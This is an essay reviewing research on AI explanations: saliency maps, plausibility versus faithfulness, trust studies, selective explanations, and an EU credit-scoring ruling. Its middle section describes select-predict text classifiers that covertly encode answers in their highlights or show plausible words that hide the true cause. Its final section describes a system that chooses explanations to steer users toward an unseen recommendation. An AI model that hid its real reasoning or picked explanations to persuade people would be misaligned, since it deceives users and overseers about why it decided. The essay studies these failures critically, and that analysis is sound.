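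Maps did not help people predict errors between very similar classes, such as two species of fox. Müller suspects this is because the maps looked almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Yang and colleagues' formula leads to the same result. A person would draw nearly the same map for either fox, so the AI's map would be about equally similar to both and would not help the person predict the AI's answer.

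### Judging the model as a whole

Someone who has watched a classifier label 38 of 40 photographs correctly has good evidence of its accuracy on similar photographs. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) asked whether odd explanations could outweigh that kind of evidence.

Researchers showed 60 students the results of a supposed classifier for cats and dogs. The classifier was not real, so the researchers could fix its accuracy at exactly 95% or 70% over the 40 photographs each student reviewed. Some students saw no explanations, others saw red boxes over meaningful features such as eyes, ears and snouts, and the rest saw boxes over background trees or nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and revised them until people in preliminary tests reliably agreed about which ones made sense.

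Each student then predicted whether the classifier would be right about each of 50 new photographs, shown without labels or boxes. Students who had seen meaningless boxes expected more errors than those who had seen meaningful boxes or none, at both levels of classifier accuracy. When later asked to estimate the accuracy as a percentage, they also gave lower figures than students who had seen no boxes. Nourani and colleagues don't report a significant difference between meaningless and meaningful boxes for that question, so the evidence from the predictions is stronger.

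Meaningful boxes did not raise perceived accuracy above the level without explanations. The study had only about ten students in each combination of accuracy and explanation, so it could easily have missed a small gain. But if the result holds, an implausible map lowers users' confidence in a model, and replacing it with a plausible one only restores their confidence to what it would have been with no map.

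Yang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this effect. It describes how a map changes a guess about one picture. A box over a tree looks no more like a reason for "cat" than for "dog", so the guess should stay the same. The students seem to have drawn a broader conclusion about the classifier and applied it to photographs they had no map for. Nourani and colleagues suggest that this happened because people tend not to trust what they don't understand.

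The boxes were made by hand, with no model behind them, so the study tests plausibility in isolation but can't test faithfulness. Real saliency maps are also less consistent than these boxes, and a user who saw one strange map among many sensible ones might well react less strongly.

### When the answer is also a surprise

The owner of the dog on the lawn got the answer they expected, but the focus was strange. When the answer itself is unexpected, people want something different from an explanation. In conversation, people often explain why something the listener expected didn't happen, rather than why the actual event did.

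In *That's (not) the output I expected!* (2021), Riveiro and Thill tested whether the kind of explanation people need from an AI depends on whether they expected its output. They showed 181 participants a text classifier's outputs with either a factual explanation, which gave the reason for the output, or a counterfactual one, which gave the reason for this output rather than another. As Riveiro and Thill had predicted, factual explanations suited outputs that matched people's expectations. Neither kind seemed appropriate for unexpected outputs, although the counterfactual explanations contained some of what was needed.

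An ordinary saliency map is closer to a factual explanation, because it shows what counted towards the class the model predicted. That makes it poorly suited to someone wondering why the model didn't predict a different class.

In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) then asked people which explanation they would prefer. Most participants didn't want an explanation when the output matched their expectations. If the same is true of images, the dog's owner would have been content with the word "dog", and the overlay raised a doubt about the classifier that they might never have had. These studies used text and asked about the explanations themselves, so they don't show how an unexpected map affects trust. Riveiro leads a project, described in Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*, that aims to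 model what people expect and to test tailored explanations with clinicians and teachers.

In the doctoral thesis *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications*, Alqaraawi (2022) studied a simpler kind of feedback, the coloured dots that some camera apps draw over patterns their software has detected. Alqaraawi found that the dots could help users, provided they appeared in line with what users expected.

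### Doctors and developers

Most of these participants were students or members of the public looking at everyday objects. A radiologist has much firmer expectations about where to look, and might find a strange focus more alarming or be better able to judge whether it makes sense. Müller's review, which covers studies up to February 2024, contains little evidence either way. Only six of its 68 studies tested experts in the subject of the images, and four tested AI experts.

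Saliency maps usually did not improve doctors' classification of medical images compared with no explanation. In one study, the maps helped doctors detect disease only when the AI was correct, and they also led doctors to diagnose problems in normal images. These doctors relied on the AI too much. This suggests that expertise doesn't reliably protect people from being misled by a map, though it doesn't show how doctors respond when a map highlights something they consider irrelevant.

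The reaction of AI developers is clearer. In interviews, professional developers described using saliency maps to spot unreasonable focus that they could investigate, and to form and test ideas about which features a model was using. But some settled on a problem after seeing a few examples and stopped looking for others. People also tended to assume that whatever a map highlighted was relevant when the model was right and irrelevant when it was wrong. This makes shortcuts easy to miss, because a model that relies on one gives correct answers as long as the shortcut works.

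### Distrust that is warranted and distrust that is not

Some losses of trust are justified, and the designer doesn't need to repair them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Alqaraawi and colleagues recount that participants first judged ten of its predictions without explanations and then saw the same predictions with them. Their trust fell, as the researchers had intended, and rightly so, because the classifier would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

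Alqaraawi and colleagues object that this classifier was very simple and had an obvious bias. Even so, the studies that Müller reviewed support saliency maps most consistently in tasks like this, where people have to detect a bias. In two of them, people who saw maps became less willing to recommend a biased model for sale and more willing to recommend a normal one, although they didn't reject the biased one completely. This is some evidence that maps can help people distrust the right models, as well as making them more suspicious in general.

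However, in another study in the review, maps helped people recognise that a model relied on an artefact in the data, but were less useful for establishing that it did not. If maps generally have this limit, users of a sound model with an odd focus, like the program that assessed breast cancer partly from the tissue around the tumour, will need some other reason to trust it.

Whether distrust is warranted also depends on what the user is deciding. Take the lump classifier again, whose accuracy at hospital B was 58% if it used needle marks and 92% if it used a real sign of cancer. Suppose a doctor at hospital B thinks at first that there is a 10% chance of a shortcut, and that seeing the map raises this to 50%. The accuracy the doctor should expect was

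$$0.9 \times 92\% + 0.1 \times 58\% = 88.6\%$$

before the map, and is now

$$0.5 \times 92\% + 0.5 \times 58\% = 75\%$$

The doctor is right to become more cautious, even if the classifier later turns out to be using the real sign. Once tests at hospital B have shown that its accuracy is 92%, the reason for the extra caution is gone. A doctor at hospital A should keep expecting the 94% measured there, whatever the map shows, as long as the hospital makes and selects its scans in the same way. If the map is wrong about the model, it gives both doctors reason to distrust the map but not the classifier.

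The students in Nourani and colleagues' experiment were in the same position as the doctor at hospital A. The new photographs came from the same collection as the ones they had reviewed, so the accuracy they had already seen was the best guide to the rest, and those who lowered their estimates because of the boxes were mistaken. If the new photographs had been taken somewhere else, they would have had a good reason to expect more errors from a classifier that seemed to recognise cats by the trees behind them.

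## When does matching expectations misrepresent the model?

In a study by Nourani and colleagues, students were more pessimistic about a classifier when boxes highlighted background trees than when they highlighted eyes and snouts, although its accuracy was the same. People also use saliency maps to learn which parts of the input the output depends on, and a map can mislead them about this even when their trust in the model is justified. So the boxes over eyes and snouts weren't necessarily the better explanation just because they didn't discourage people from trusting a classifier that worked.

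An explanation misrepresents a model when a reader who takes it as intended forms false beliefs about which changes to the input would change the output. Designs need a standard that compares these beliefs with the model, because faithfulness compares only the explanation with the model.

### Three maps of the dog

The classifier in the four-patch example gave "dog" a probability of 0.90. Deleting the grass lowered this by 0.40, the face by 0.05 and the ear by 0.03.

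Suppose the overlay covers the grass in red, with the caption "Removing the red area lowers the probability of 'dog' the most". One user takes red as a warning, concludes that the grass confused the classifier, and crops it out. The probability falls to 0.50. The user's belief was false, but the map did not misrepresent the classifier, because the user ignored the caption. If most users read red as a warning, however, the map does misrepresent the classifier, despite the caption. The intended reading has to be the one that the whole display suggests to an ordinary user, because otherwise any map could be justified by adding a caption.

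A second map highlights only the face and the ear and is captioned, "Parts of the animal only. The background had a larger effect." A user who reads it will correctly expect a small change from covering the face and a larger one from covering the background. The caption "Some areas are not shown" would not be enough, because people would still assume that the map showed the most important areas. A partial map can meet the standard if its label corrects the false belief the omission would otherwise cause, though that doesn't settle when leaving something out is a good design choice.

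The third map highlights the face and has no caption. A user will probably think that covering the face would change the classifier's answer and that covering the grass would hardly affect it. Both beliefs are false, so the map misrepresents the classifier, even though "dog" is the right answer.

### Highlights that are faithful and still mislead

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg show that a guarantee about the model's computation may not prevent misrepresentation. They examine text classifiers made of two networks. A selector picks some of the words, and a predictor gives an answer after receiving only those words. For a text $x$, the selector $m_s$ outputs a mask with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. The predictor $m_p$ then gives the answer:

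$$m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) \odot x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means applying the mask to the text. The user sees the selected words highlighted. Researchers generally call such a highlight faithful, because the predictor provably received nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways it can still mislead.

They call the first a *Trojan explanation*, which carries information in a way its reader would not expect. Training adjusts both networks to produce correct answers, and nothing prevents them from developing a code. The selector might highlight words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, and the predictor could then answer from the position and ignore the words. The number of commas in the highlighted text could also serve as a code.

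Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this was possible in practice by training another network to guess a system's answer from the mask alone, without any words. They tried up to three kinds of select-predict system on each task.

| Task | Correct by guessing | Correct from the mask alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 50% | 52–63% |
| Full film reviews | 50% | 54–69% |
| Electronics reviews | 50% | 58–61% |
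| News articles | 25% | 35–42% |
| Clinical trial reports | 33% | 33–39% |
| Newsgroup posts | 5% | 9–11% |

The masks usually revealed something about the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used that information. Some of the signal could also have an innocent explanation, since reviewers may put praise and complaints in different places, and the mask shows how long the text is.

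A second test is less open to these objections because it has a better baseline. Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the answer from the length of the highlighted words and the number of punctuation marks and capital letters in them, then did the same with the full text. For film reviews, accuracy was 51% with the full text and 52% to 58% with the highlighted words. For news articles, it was 41% with the full text and 43% to 48% with the highlighted words. The differences are small, but they suggest that selecting words can concentrate information in features that readers would ignore.

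The second failure is the *dominant selector*, which chooses the answer itself and then passes on words that will make the predictor agree. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented film review as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The system wrongly classifies it as negative because "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in its training data. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the answer positive. But the selector highlights "disappointed", because it has learned to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid citing a country's name as a reason for disliking a film.

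This works because the predictor learns to use the highlighted word as a signal of the selector's hidden decision. Suppose that only 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, since people also write "not disappointed". If the selector highlights the word only when its own computation already points to a negative review, and 90% of those reviews are negative, the predictor will learn that "disappointed" means a negative review 90% of the time.

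The highlight is faithful in the technical sense and looks sensible, but it misleads the reader about what would happen if the film were about Hawaii. Training the selector to match human expectations made this worse, because it rewarded highlighting something other than the word that mattered.

### What people read into an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the usual definition of faithfulness is incomplete. They borrow two ideas from research on how people explain behaviour: *causal attribution*, which identifies the chain of events that produced a decision, and *social attribution*, which identifies the purpose or intention people see behind it. People also attribute intentions to machines. For example, someone who notices that a translation system always makes doctors male may say that it "believes" all doctors are men.

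People who see highlighted words may assume that the words are a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or that they are evidence for a decision already made. An explanation has *aligned faithfulness* if it accurately describes the causal chain behind the decision and the system also behaves as people infer from the explanation. A select-predict system doesn't guarantee that either reading is correct, because the selector may have determined the answer before choosing the words and may have used words it didn't pass on to the predictor.

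Designers have limited control over what people infer, but they can choose how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore start from the reading of highlights as evidence and reverse the order of the steps, in a scheme they call *predict-select-verify*. The predictor first gives an answer from the full text, $\hat{y} = m_p(x)$. The selector then looks for a mask $h$ that meets the condition

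$$m_p(h \odot x) = \hat{y}$$

and the system checks that it does. The highlight can't cause the answer, so neither a code nor a dominant selector can influence it. Accuracy doesn't suffer either, because the predictor uses the whole text. By comparison, select-predict systems made 13% to 22% more errors on full film reviews than similar classifiers that read everything.

The check shows only that the highlighted words are enough to produce the same answer. In the film review, a predictor that reads the whole text might answer "negative" because of "Iran", and also answer "negative" when given only "disappointed". The highlight would pass the check, even though replacing "disappointed" with "pleased" in the full review might not change the answer. A caption could accurately say "These words alone would give the same answer", but without a caption many users would probably assume that the answer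 depends on these words, which might be false.

Jacovi and Goldberg also propose a contrastive version, which shows a developer more directly what a particular change to the input does. In one example, a classifier labelled a news story about a fault in Siemens mobile phones as science and technology instead of business. It gave the right label without the headline, but restoring just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought the error back. The highlighted words show the effect of that change even if they don't look like good reasons for either label.

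### The argument against plausibility as a goal

If people prefer explanations that match their expectations, it seems natural to reward explanation methods for producing them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* had already warned that it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and object to pursuing plausibility at all. Their argument has roughly four premises:

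1. People give explanations for different purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame and persuading.
2. Someone who asks for an explanation of a model's output wants to understand how the model reached it. They are not asking the model to persuade them that it is right, even if it is.
3. Plausibility serves persuasion, because it measures how convincing an explanation is whether or not the explanation is faithful.
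4. If the model is wrong, a convincing explanation makes an innocent mistake more like a lie.

The paper concludes that designers should help users follow what the model did and let them decide whether it makes sense. The third premise is the easiest to question, since a designer might want explanations to be plausible so that they are easier to understand.

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin, Li and Hamarneh answer six common reasons for valuing plausibility, including that familiar features make an explanation easier to understand. They accept this but argue that there are other ways to make explanations understandable. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes bees from flies and highlights a flower. The highlighting alone is baffling, but when text describes the flower, people can follow how the classifier reached its answer, even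 though they wouldn't use a flower to identify a bee.

Another reason given for making explanations plausible is that they make a model more transparent. Jin and colleagues reply that once the explanation is fixed, its plausibility and faithfulness scores are independent. This shows that one score can't replace the other, but the two could still be correlated across many explanations. If most models in some field relied on the same features as people, plausible explanations would be faithful more often than implausible ones. A designer would have to check that this was true before relying on it.

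Jin and colleagues object to treating human explanations as the correct answer for a model, because people and models reach decisions differently. The practice may seem fair because people also judge human explainers by comparing their reasons with familiar ones.

A fourth reason is that a plausible map may show that the model has learned the right features. Jin and colleagues argue that this reasoning conflates two ways of getting a more plausible map. Training the model to use different features may improve it, but that is a separate proposal with its own problems. Switching to a different explanation method doesn't change the model, so a more plausible map obtained that way isn't evidence that the model is better.

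One study tested what happens when designers choose an explanation method by its plausibility. It compared 16 methods on networks that graded brain tumours and counted misleading explanations, meaning plausible explanations of wrong answers. Methods with more plausible maps on average also produced more misleading ones. This follows partly from the definition, because a method that highlights the tumour more strongly in every scan will also do so when the network is wrong. Still, the result shows why a designer shouldn't pick a method just because its maps look good.

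### Plausibility, trust and accuracy

The two remaining reasons are that plausible explanations make a system more trustworthy and that they indicate a correct answer. Jin and colleagues agree that plausible explanations increase trust in individual answers. In their study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with help from a model and rated from 0 to 10 how closely its maps matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when the surgeon's final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it didn't.

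The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how easy each scan was. However, the doctors had given an initial judgement before they saw the model's answer, so some may have rated a map highly because they agreed with the diagnosis. The data also don't show whether a doctor who agreed with the model had followed it.

Trust in a model's answers is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. According to Jin and colleagues, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that explanations that look acceptable can raise trust in an untrustworthy model. Jin and colleagues also prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person and a model together cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

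A simple version of the proof assumes that the person either accepts the model's answer or ignores it and answers alone. Let $H$ be the person's accuracy, $A$ the model's, and $a$ the share of answers the person accepts. If acceptance has nothing to do with who is right, their joint accuracy is

$$T = aA + (1-a)H$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of $A$ and $H$. If the person is right 80% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time and the acceptance rate is 70%, the result is 87%. More persuasive maps could raise this to at most 90%, and the person would then contribute nothing.

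Now suppose that the maps look plausible mainly when the model is right, so the person accepts 90% of its right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 cases, the person accepts 810 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The person answers the other 160 cases alone and gets 128 right, if those cases are no harder than the rest. The total is 938 right answers, or 93.8%, which is better than the person or the model would do alone.

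Jin and colleagues' earlier work on two medical tasks found no statistical difference in the plausibility of maps between correct and incorrect predictions. Another of their studies, on grading brain tumours, found correlations of around 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision. A plausible map is therefore weak evidence at best that the answer is right. Jin and colleagues recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods, but would use it as an intermediate measure, for example to test whether a method's maps are less plausible when the model makes a mistake.

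### The argument for plausibility

Other researchers think that an explanation is useless if it means nothing to its reader. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility the most fundamental property of a valid explanation and a necessary condition for every purpose. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues similarly that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and plausible to be intelligible, because plausibility helps people make sense of what they see. If plausibility means using the features people would use, Jin and colleagues' flower example is a counterexample to the claim that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible.

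Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, consider plausibility as important as faithfulness and argue that an explanation can be valuable to users without being strictly faithful. Their method for image models did well on both. On photographs of Mexican buildings, one version agreed more closely with where people looked than any other method they compared, and it also had the best results on the deletion and insertion tests, which measure faithfulness. This is evidence that designers don't always have to give up one for the other, but it doesn't show what they should do when the two conflict.

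Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications in *Unifying VXAI*. They list plausibility among seven desirable properties of explanations, alongside fidelity, their term for faithfulness. They regard studies with people as the gold standard for testing whether explanations help, but don't think looking sensible is enough. A sensible map might result from two errors, if the model uses the wrong region and the explanation method fails to show it.

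*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that faithfulness is the wrong priority for most users. It proposes "explanatory AI", which would put an output in the context of the user's work and draw on knowledge of the field. The paper reports that users never said they wanted to understand how the algorithm works, and it would give up some algorithmic detail for *contextual plausibility*, meaning that the explanation makes sense to this user in this situation.

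That only partly challenges the second premise of Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. A patient may not care how a network calculates its output but still want to know whether the tumour or a mark from a biopsy needle determined the diagnosis. An explanation that omits the calculation need not mislead the patient about what the diagnosis depended on, but one that names the wrong cause would. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* itself warns that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful, factually true or valid in the field, and treats plausibility as one criterion among several.

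Some of the disagreement comes from using "plausible" in different senses. For Jacovi and Goldberg, a plausible explanation is a convincing one. In explanatory AI, it is one that makes sense to the user. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works. By that definition, a map highlighting the grass would be plausible to someone who already knew that the classifier relied on grass. The paper considers both plausibility and faithfulness desirable, but warns that an explanation that is only plausible may deceive people about the model's reasons.

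People give different explanations, so agreement with human explanations depends on whose are used. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises comparisons with a single human explanation and recommends allowing several valid ones when a task is ambiguous or subjective. It also notes that plausibility depends on the judge's expertise and background. A pathologist who knows that the tissue around a tumour matters will find a map highlighting that tissue more plausible than a colleague who doesn't.

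Designers have good reason to consider plausibility once an explanation is faithful enough, but plausibility does not justify accepting false beliefs about what the model depends on. Jin and colleagues point out that a model can have several explanations that are about equally faithful. There is no harm in choosing the one that users find easiest to follow.

### The procedure actually applied

For some decisions about people, European law requires an explanation that is true and understandable. The case that established this began in Austria, where a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet didn't give the customer enough information about how the assessment worked.

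The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on its judgment in case C-203/22, says that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the company responsible must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the judgment's requirement that the information be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

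The Court suggests it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This suggestion is close to the standard for misrepresentation, which also concerns what people believe would change the output. If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

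The judgment concerns automated decisions that use personal data, so it wouldn't apply to a classifier that recognises dogs. But in a case like the Austrian one, it seems to leave little room for replacing the real reason with a more acceptable one. Suppose a credit model rejects an applicant mainly because of their postcode, and the lender cites their income because applicants find that more reasonable. The applicant might spend a year raising their income, apply again from the same address and be rejected again.

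## Can an explanation leave out what users find irrelevant?

A lender could give a rejected applicant three true reasons and leave out the postcode that decided the case. The applicant might then work on the wrong problem, just as they might if the lender had given a false reason. Designers face a similar choice with saliency maps, because they can easily make a map match users' expectations by removing the parts that look odd.

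People often leave things out of explanations. A fatal car crash can have dozens of causes, and few people would want to hear them all. Psychologists have found that people tend to mention unusual causes, such as a sudden lane change, and skip ordinary ones, such as driving at 75 mph on a highway. People also favour causes that someone could have changed, such as the driver being drunk, and causes that seem especially important. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Selective Explanations* that AI explanations should be selective too. Existing methods identify a model's reasons but don't select the ones worth telling a particular person.

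### How to select

In Lai and colleagues' framework, a designer asks people about a small sample of inputs, for example which words in ten film reviews matter for judging whether the reviewer liked the film. The designer then trains a small *belief prediction model* on the answers. It predicts what an explanation's recipient would think about parts of inputs they haven't seen, and the designer uses these predictions to decide what to emphasise. The original model and its attributions stay the same.

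What to ask people depends on the goal. *Relevance* prioritizes what the recipient considers important for the task. This suits someone deciding whether to accept a prediction, or an auditor, who might want to see race, gender and anything that correlates with them. *Abnormality* prioritizes what the recipient would find surprising, which helps developers find faults and analysts discover new patterns. *Changeability* prioritizes what the recipient can act on. For instance, a rejected loan applicant can usually make fewer credit enquiries more easily than greatly increase their income.

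The goals of showing relevant words and showing abnormal ones can lead to opposite explanations. A word that seems unrelated to the task would rank last for relevance and first for abnormality.

The input can come from the recipients themselves, a panel of similar people or experts in the subject. Asking each recipient makes the explanation personal but takes their time. A panel saves them that time, but it may be little use for judging what people can change, because one applicant may be able to change things that another can't. Experts may know what matters when ordinary users don't.

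The designer also has to decide how to display the result. Hiding the unselected parts gives the cleanest display but loses information about how the model works. Greying them out makes them less prominent without removing them. A third option is to keep the original explanation and add emphasis to the selected parts, which Lai and colleagues suggest when faithfulness is critical.

### A test with film reviews

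Lai and colleagues designed an explanation to show what users find relevant. They trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used only 200 training examples so that it would make enough mistakes to study, and it classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly. LIME, which estimates each word's contribution to the answer by altering the text, picked out the ten most important words in each review. The display coloured a word blue if it counted towards a positive answer and red if it counted towards a negative one.

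The belief prediction model was a logistic regression, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum into a probability. Its inputs were word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, so it could generalise from about 100 labels per user to words the user had never judged. If it predicted that the user would find one of LIME's ten words irrelevant, the display turned that word grey.

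In the first study, 118 participants judged 20 reviews with the classifier's help. One group saw the original explanations. The other two groups saw selective explanations based on their own input on ten earlier reviews. One of these groups had written down the words they considered important, while the other had agreed or disagreed with the words LIME highlighted.

The second study had 161 participants, who gave no input. The researchers combined the critiques from the first study by majority vote and trained one belief prediction model for everyone. Some participants judged the same 20 reviews as before, and others judged a random selection. In both studies, the researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong about half of them.

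### Which effects came from selection?

The first study found no significant effect on accuracy or on over-reliance (following the classifier when it is wrong). Participants' mistakes were concentrated on two of the 20 reviews, so the results depended heavily on those two. In the second study, which used random reviews, selective explanations made a clear difference. The last row of the table follows from the others because the classifier was right half the time.

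| | Original explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the classifier overall | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Followed it when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |

Nearly all the improvement came from participants catching more of the classifier's mistakes. The gain would probably be smaller in normal use, where the classifier makes fewer mistakes. If people behaved the same way with a classifier that was right 85.2% of the time, their accuracy would rise from

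$$0.852 \times 93.6\% + 0.148 \times 55.6\% = 88.0\%$$

to 91.2%.

However, the participants in the second study who judged the original 20 reviews showed no significant improvement, and their results were slightly worse. The evidence for better decisions therefore comes from a single comparison between two groups of about 40 people.

The effect on *perceived understanding* was more consistent. In both studies, participants who saw selective explanations agreed more strongly that they had a good understanding of how the AI made predictions, although in the first study the difference was only borderline for those who had written down their own words.

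Other effects seem to have come from giving input. In the first study, both groups that gave input found the AI more useful than the control group did, but also found the task more mentally demanding. Neither difference appeared in the second study, where participants saw selective explanations without giving any input. Lai and colleagues conclude that people liked having some control over the AI, and that giving input was extra work.

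This conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because the selective explanations in the first study also reflected each person's own preferences. A better test would ask people for input but still show some of them the original explanations.

Film reviews are also an easy case, because most people can recognise words that express an opinion. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) warns against assuming that selective explanations work everywhere. Participants in the study were less likely to express preferences about selective information in complex contexts such as medical decisions.

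Even with film reviews, selection turned some important words grey. In the first study, the words most often turned grey included "this" and "movie", but also "no" and "not". Turning "not" grey in "not good" leaves "good" as the prominent word. The belief prediction model processed each word without its context, so it couldn't account for how "not" changes the meaning of "good".

### "Great", "dull" and "Friday"

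An invented example shows how much harm hiding a word can do. Suppose a film review contains "great", "dull" and "Friday", and a classifier calls a review positive if the contributions of its words add up to more than zero. "Great" contributes +0.3, "dull" contributes −0.4 and "Friday" contributes +0.7. The total is

$$0.3 - 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.6$$

so the classifier calls the review positive.

Most people would say that "Friday" is irrelevant to whether someone liked a film. If the designer hides it, the visible contributions add up to −0.1, so the user sees a positive answer with an explanation that points to a negative one. They may conclude that the display is broken, or that the classifier gives "great" much more weight than it does. They won't guess that deleting "Friday" would reverse the answer, so the explanation has misrepresented the model.

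Greying out "Friday" avoids this if the display still shows that the word contributed +0.7. If grey replaces the blue, the user can tell that the word counted, but not in which direction or by how much.

An explanation that hides "Friday" could still help someone judge the film. If the review is negative, the visible words point to the right answer, and the user may overrule the classifier. Something similar may explain the results with film reviews. For reviews that the classifier got wrong, greying out words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. An explanation can therefore improve a user's decisions while giving them a worse idea of the model, which leaves them unprepared for the next review that the classifier gets wrong because of "Friday".

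Lai and colleagues tested greying out, not hiding, so their results don't show that hiding words would have been equally helpful.

### When is it safe to hide something?

Let $S$ be the sum of the contributions shown, and let $H$ be the total size of the hidden contributions, ignoring their signs. If contributions add up, then deleting any or all of the hidden words leaves a score between $S-H$ and $S+H$. The score can't change sign if

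$$|S| > H$$

When this condition holds, the visible words support the model's actual answer, and deleting hidden words cannot reverse that answer. In the example, $|S|$ is 0.1 and $H$ is 0.7, so the condition fails by a wide margin.

The condition isn't sufficient. Suppose the visible words are "moving" and "funny", which contribute +0.5 each, and the hidden word is "Friday", which contributes +0.9. The answer is safe, since 1.0 is greater than 0.9, but a user will assume the display includes the most important word. So no hidden word should contribute more than any visible one.

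Many small contributions can also add up to a lot, so the display should state how much is missing:

$$\text{share not shown} = \frac{H}{H + \text{total size of the contributions shown}}$$

The table applies these conditions to three invented reviews.

| Shown | Hidden | $\lvert S\rvert$ | $H$ | Share not shown | Safe to hide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" +0.3, "dull" −0.4 | "Friday" +0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 50% | No, the answer could change |
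| "moving" +0.5, "funny" +0.5 | "Friday" +0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 47% | No, the largest contribution is missing |
| "moving" +0.5, "great" +0.3 | "this" +0.05, "is" −0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 11% | Yes, if the display states the share |

If a case fails, the designer can grey out the word instead of hiding it. The calculation should also include words that the explanation method left out before any selection. For instance, a display limited to LIME's ten most important words already omits the rest of the review. Even then, a small share not shown may give false reassurance if LIME is wrong about the model or if words affect the output in combination.

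### What people read into the gaps

A label stating the missing share helps only if people take it into account. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people are bad at noticing what an explanation doesn't tell them. The study gave 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
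- a plot of how one person's prediction would change with two of the measurements
- a counterfactual, meaning a sentence that named changes that would have led to a different prediction
- the model itself, in the form of an equation or a decision tree

The researchers used simple models to guarantee that every explanation was faithful. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it couldn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart showed how much the model used body mass index (BMI) and insulin, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. So the right response to a statement that increasing them would raise the risk was "cannot infer".

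On the statements that could be judged from the explanations, participants were right 85% of the time with the plot, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. On the statements that couldn't, participants did best with the counterfactual, but were right only 39% of the time. They chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements on average, although it was correct for four.

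Participants found the bar chart and the plot easiest to understand, but these led to significantly more mistakes about missing information than the counterfactual did. When shown either the bar chart or the model itself, people who made such mistakes were more confident than people who correctly answered "cannot infer".

Some participants may have relied on what they already knew, since many people have heard that a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes. But people given a selective explanation could do the same, filling the gaps with what they expect a sensible model to use. This is a reason to be cautious about the increase in perceived understanding that Lai and colleagues found. They measured it with a single question about how well people felt they understood the AI, which can't distinguish real understanding from confident guesswork.

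Xuan and colleagues doubt that disclosing an explanation's limitations would be enough, because every explanation leaves out many things and people may not know how to apply the warnings. They suggest combining explanations that cover each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual and a chart of feature importance, but they didn't test this. A label giving the share not shown, such as "11% not shown", may be easier to use than a general warning because it is more specific. Designers should still check whether people understand it.

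### Selecting explanations to persuade

Designers can also select explanations to influence what people do. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, built a system called X-Selector for a simulated stock market. An AI predicted whether a share price would rise, fall or stay about the same. For each day there were three saliency maps and six sentences available as explanations, which made 512 possible combinations. X-Selector predicted how each combination $x$ would affect the user's trade $d_u$, and chose the one expected to bring it closest to a recommended trade $d_{AI}$:

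$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \big|\,E[d_u \mid x] - E[d_{AI}]\,\big|$$

Users never saw the recommended trade itself. When the AI's predictions were right 75% of the time, X-Selector made users follow the recommendations more closely, and they generally earned more than people who saw all nine explanations or only those supporting the AI's most likely prediction. When the AI was right only a third of the time, no better than guessing, X-Selector did not make users follow the recommendations more closely, but X-Selector users earned less than people who saw all nine explanations.

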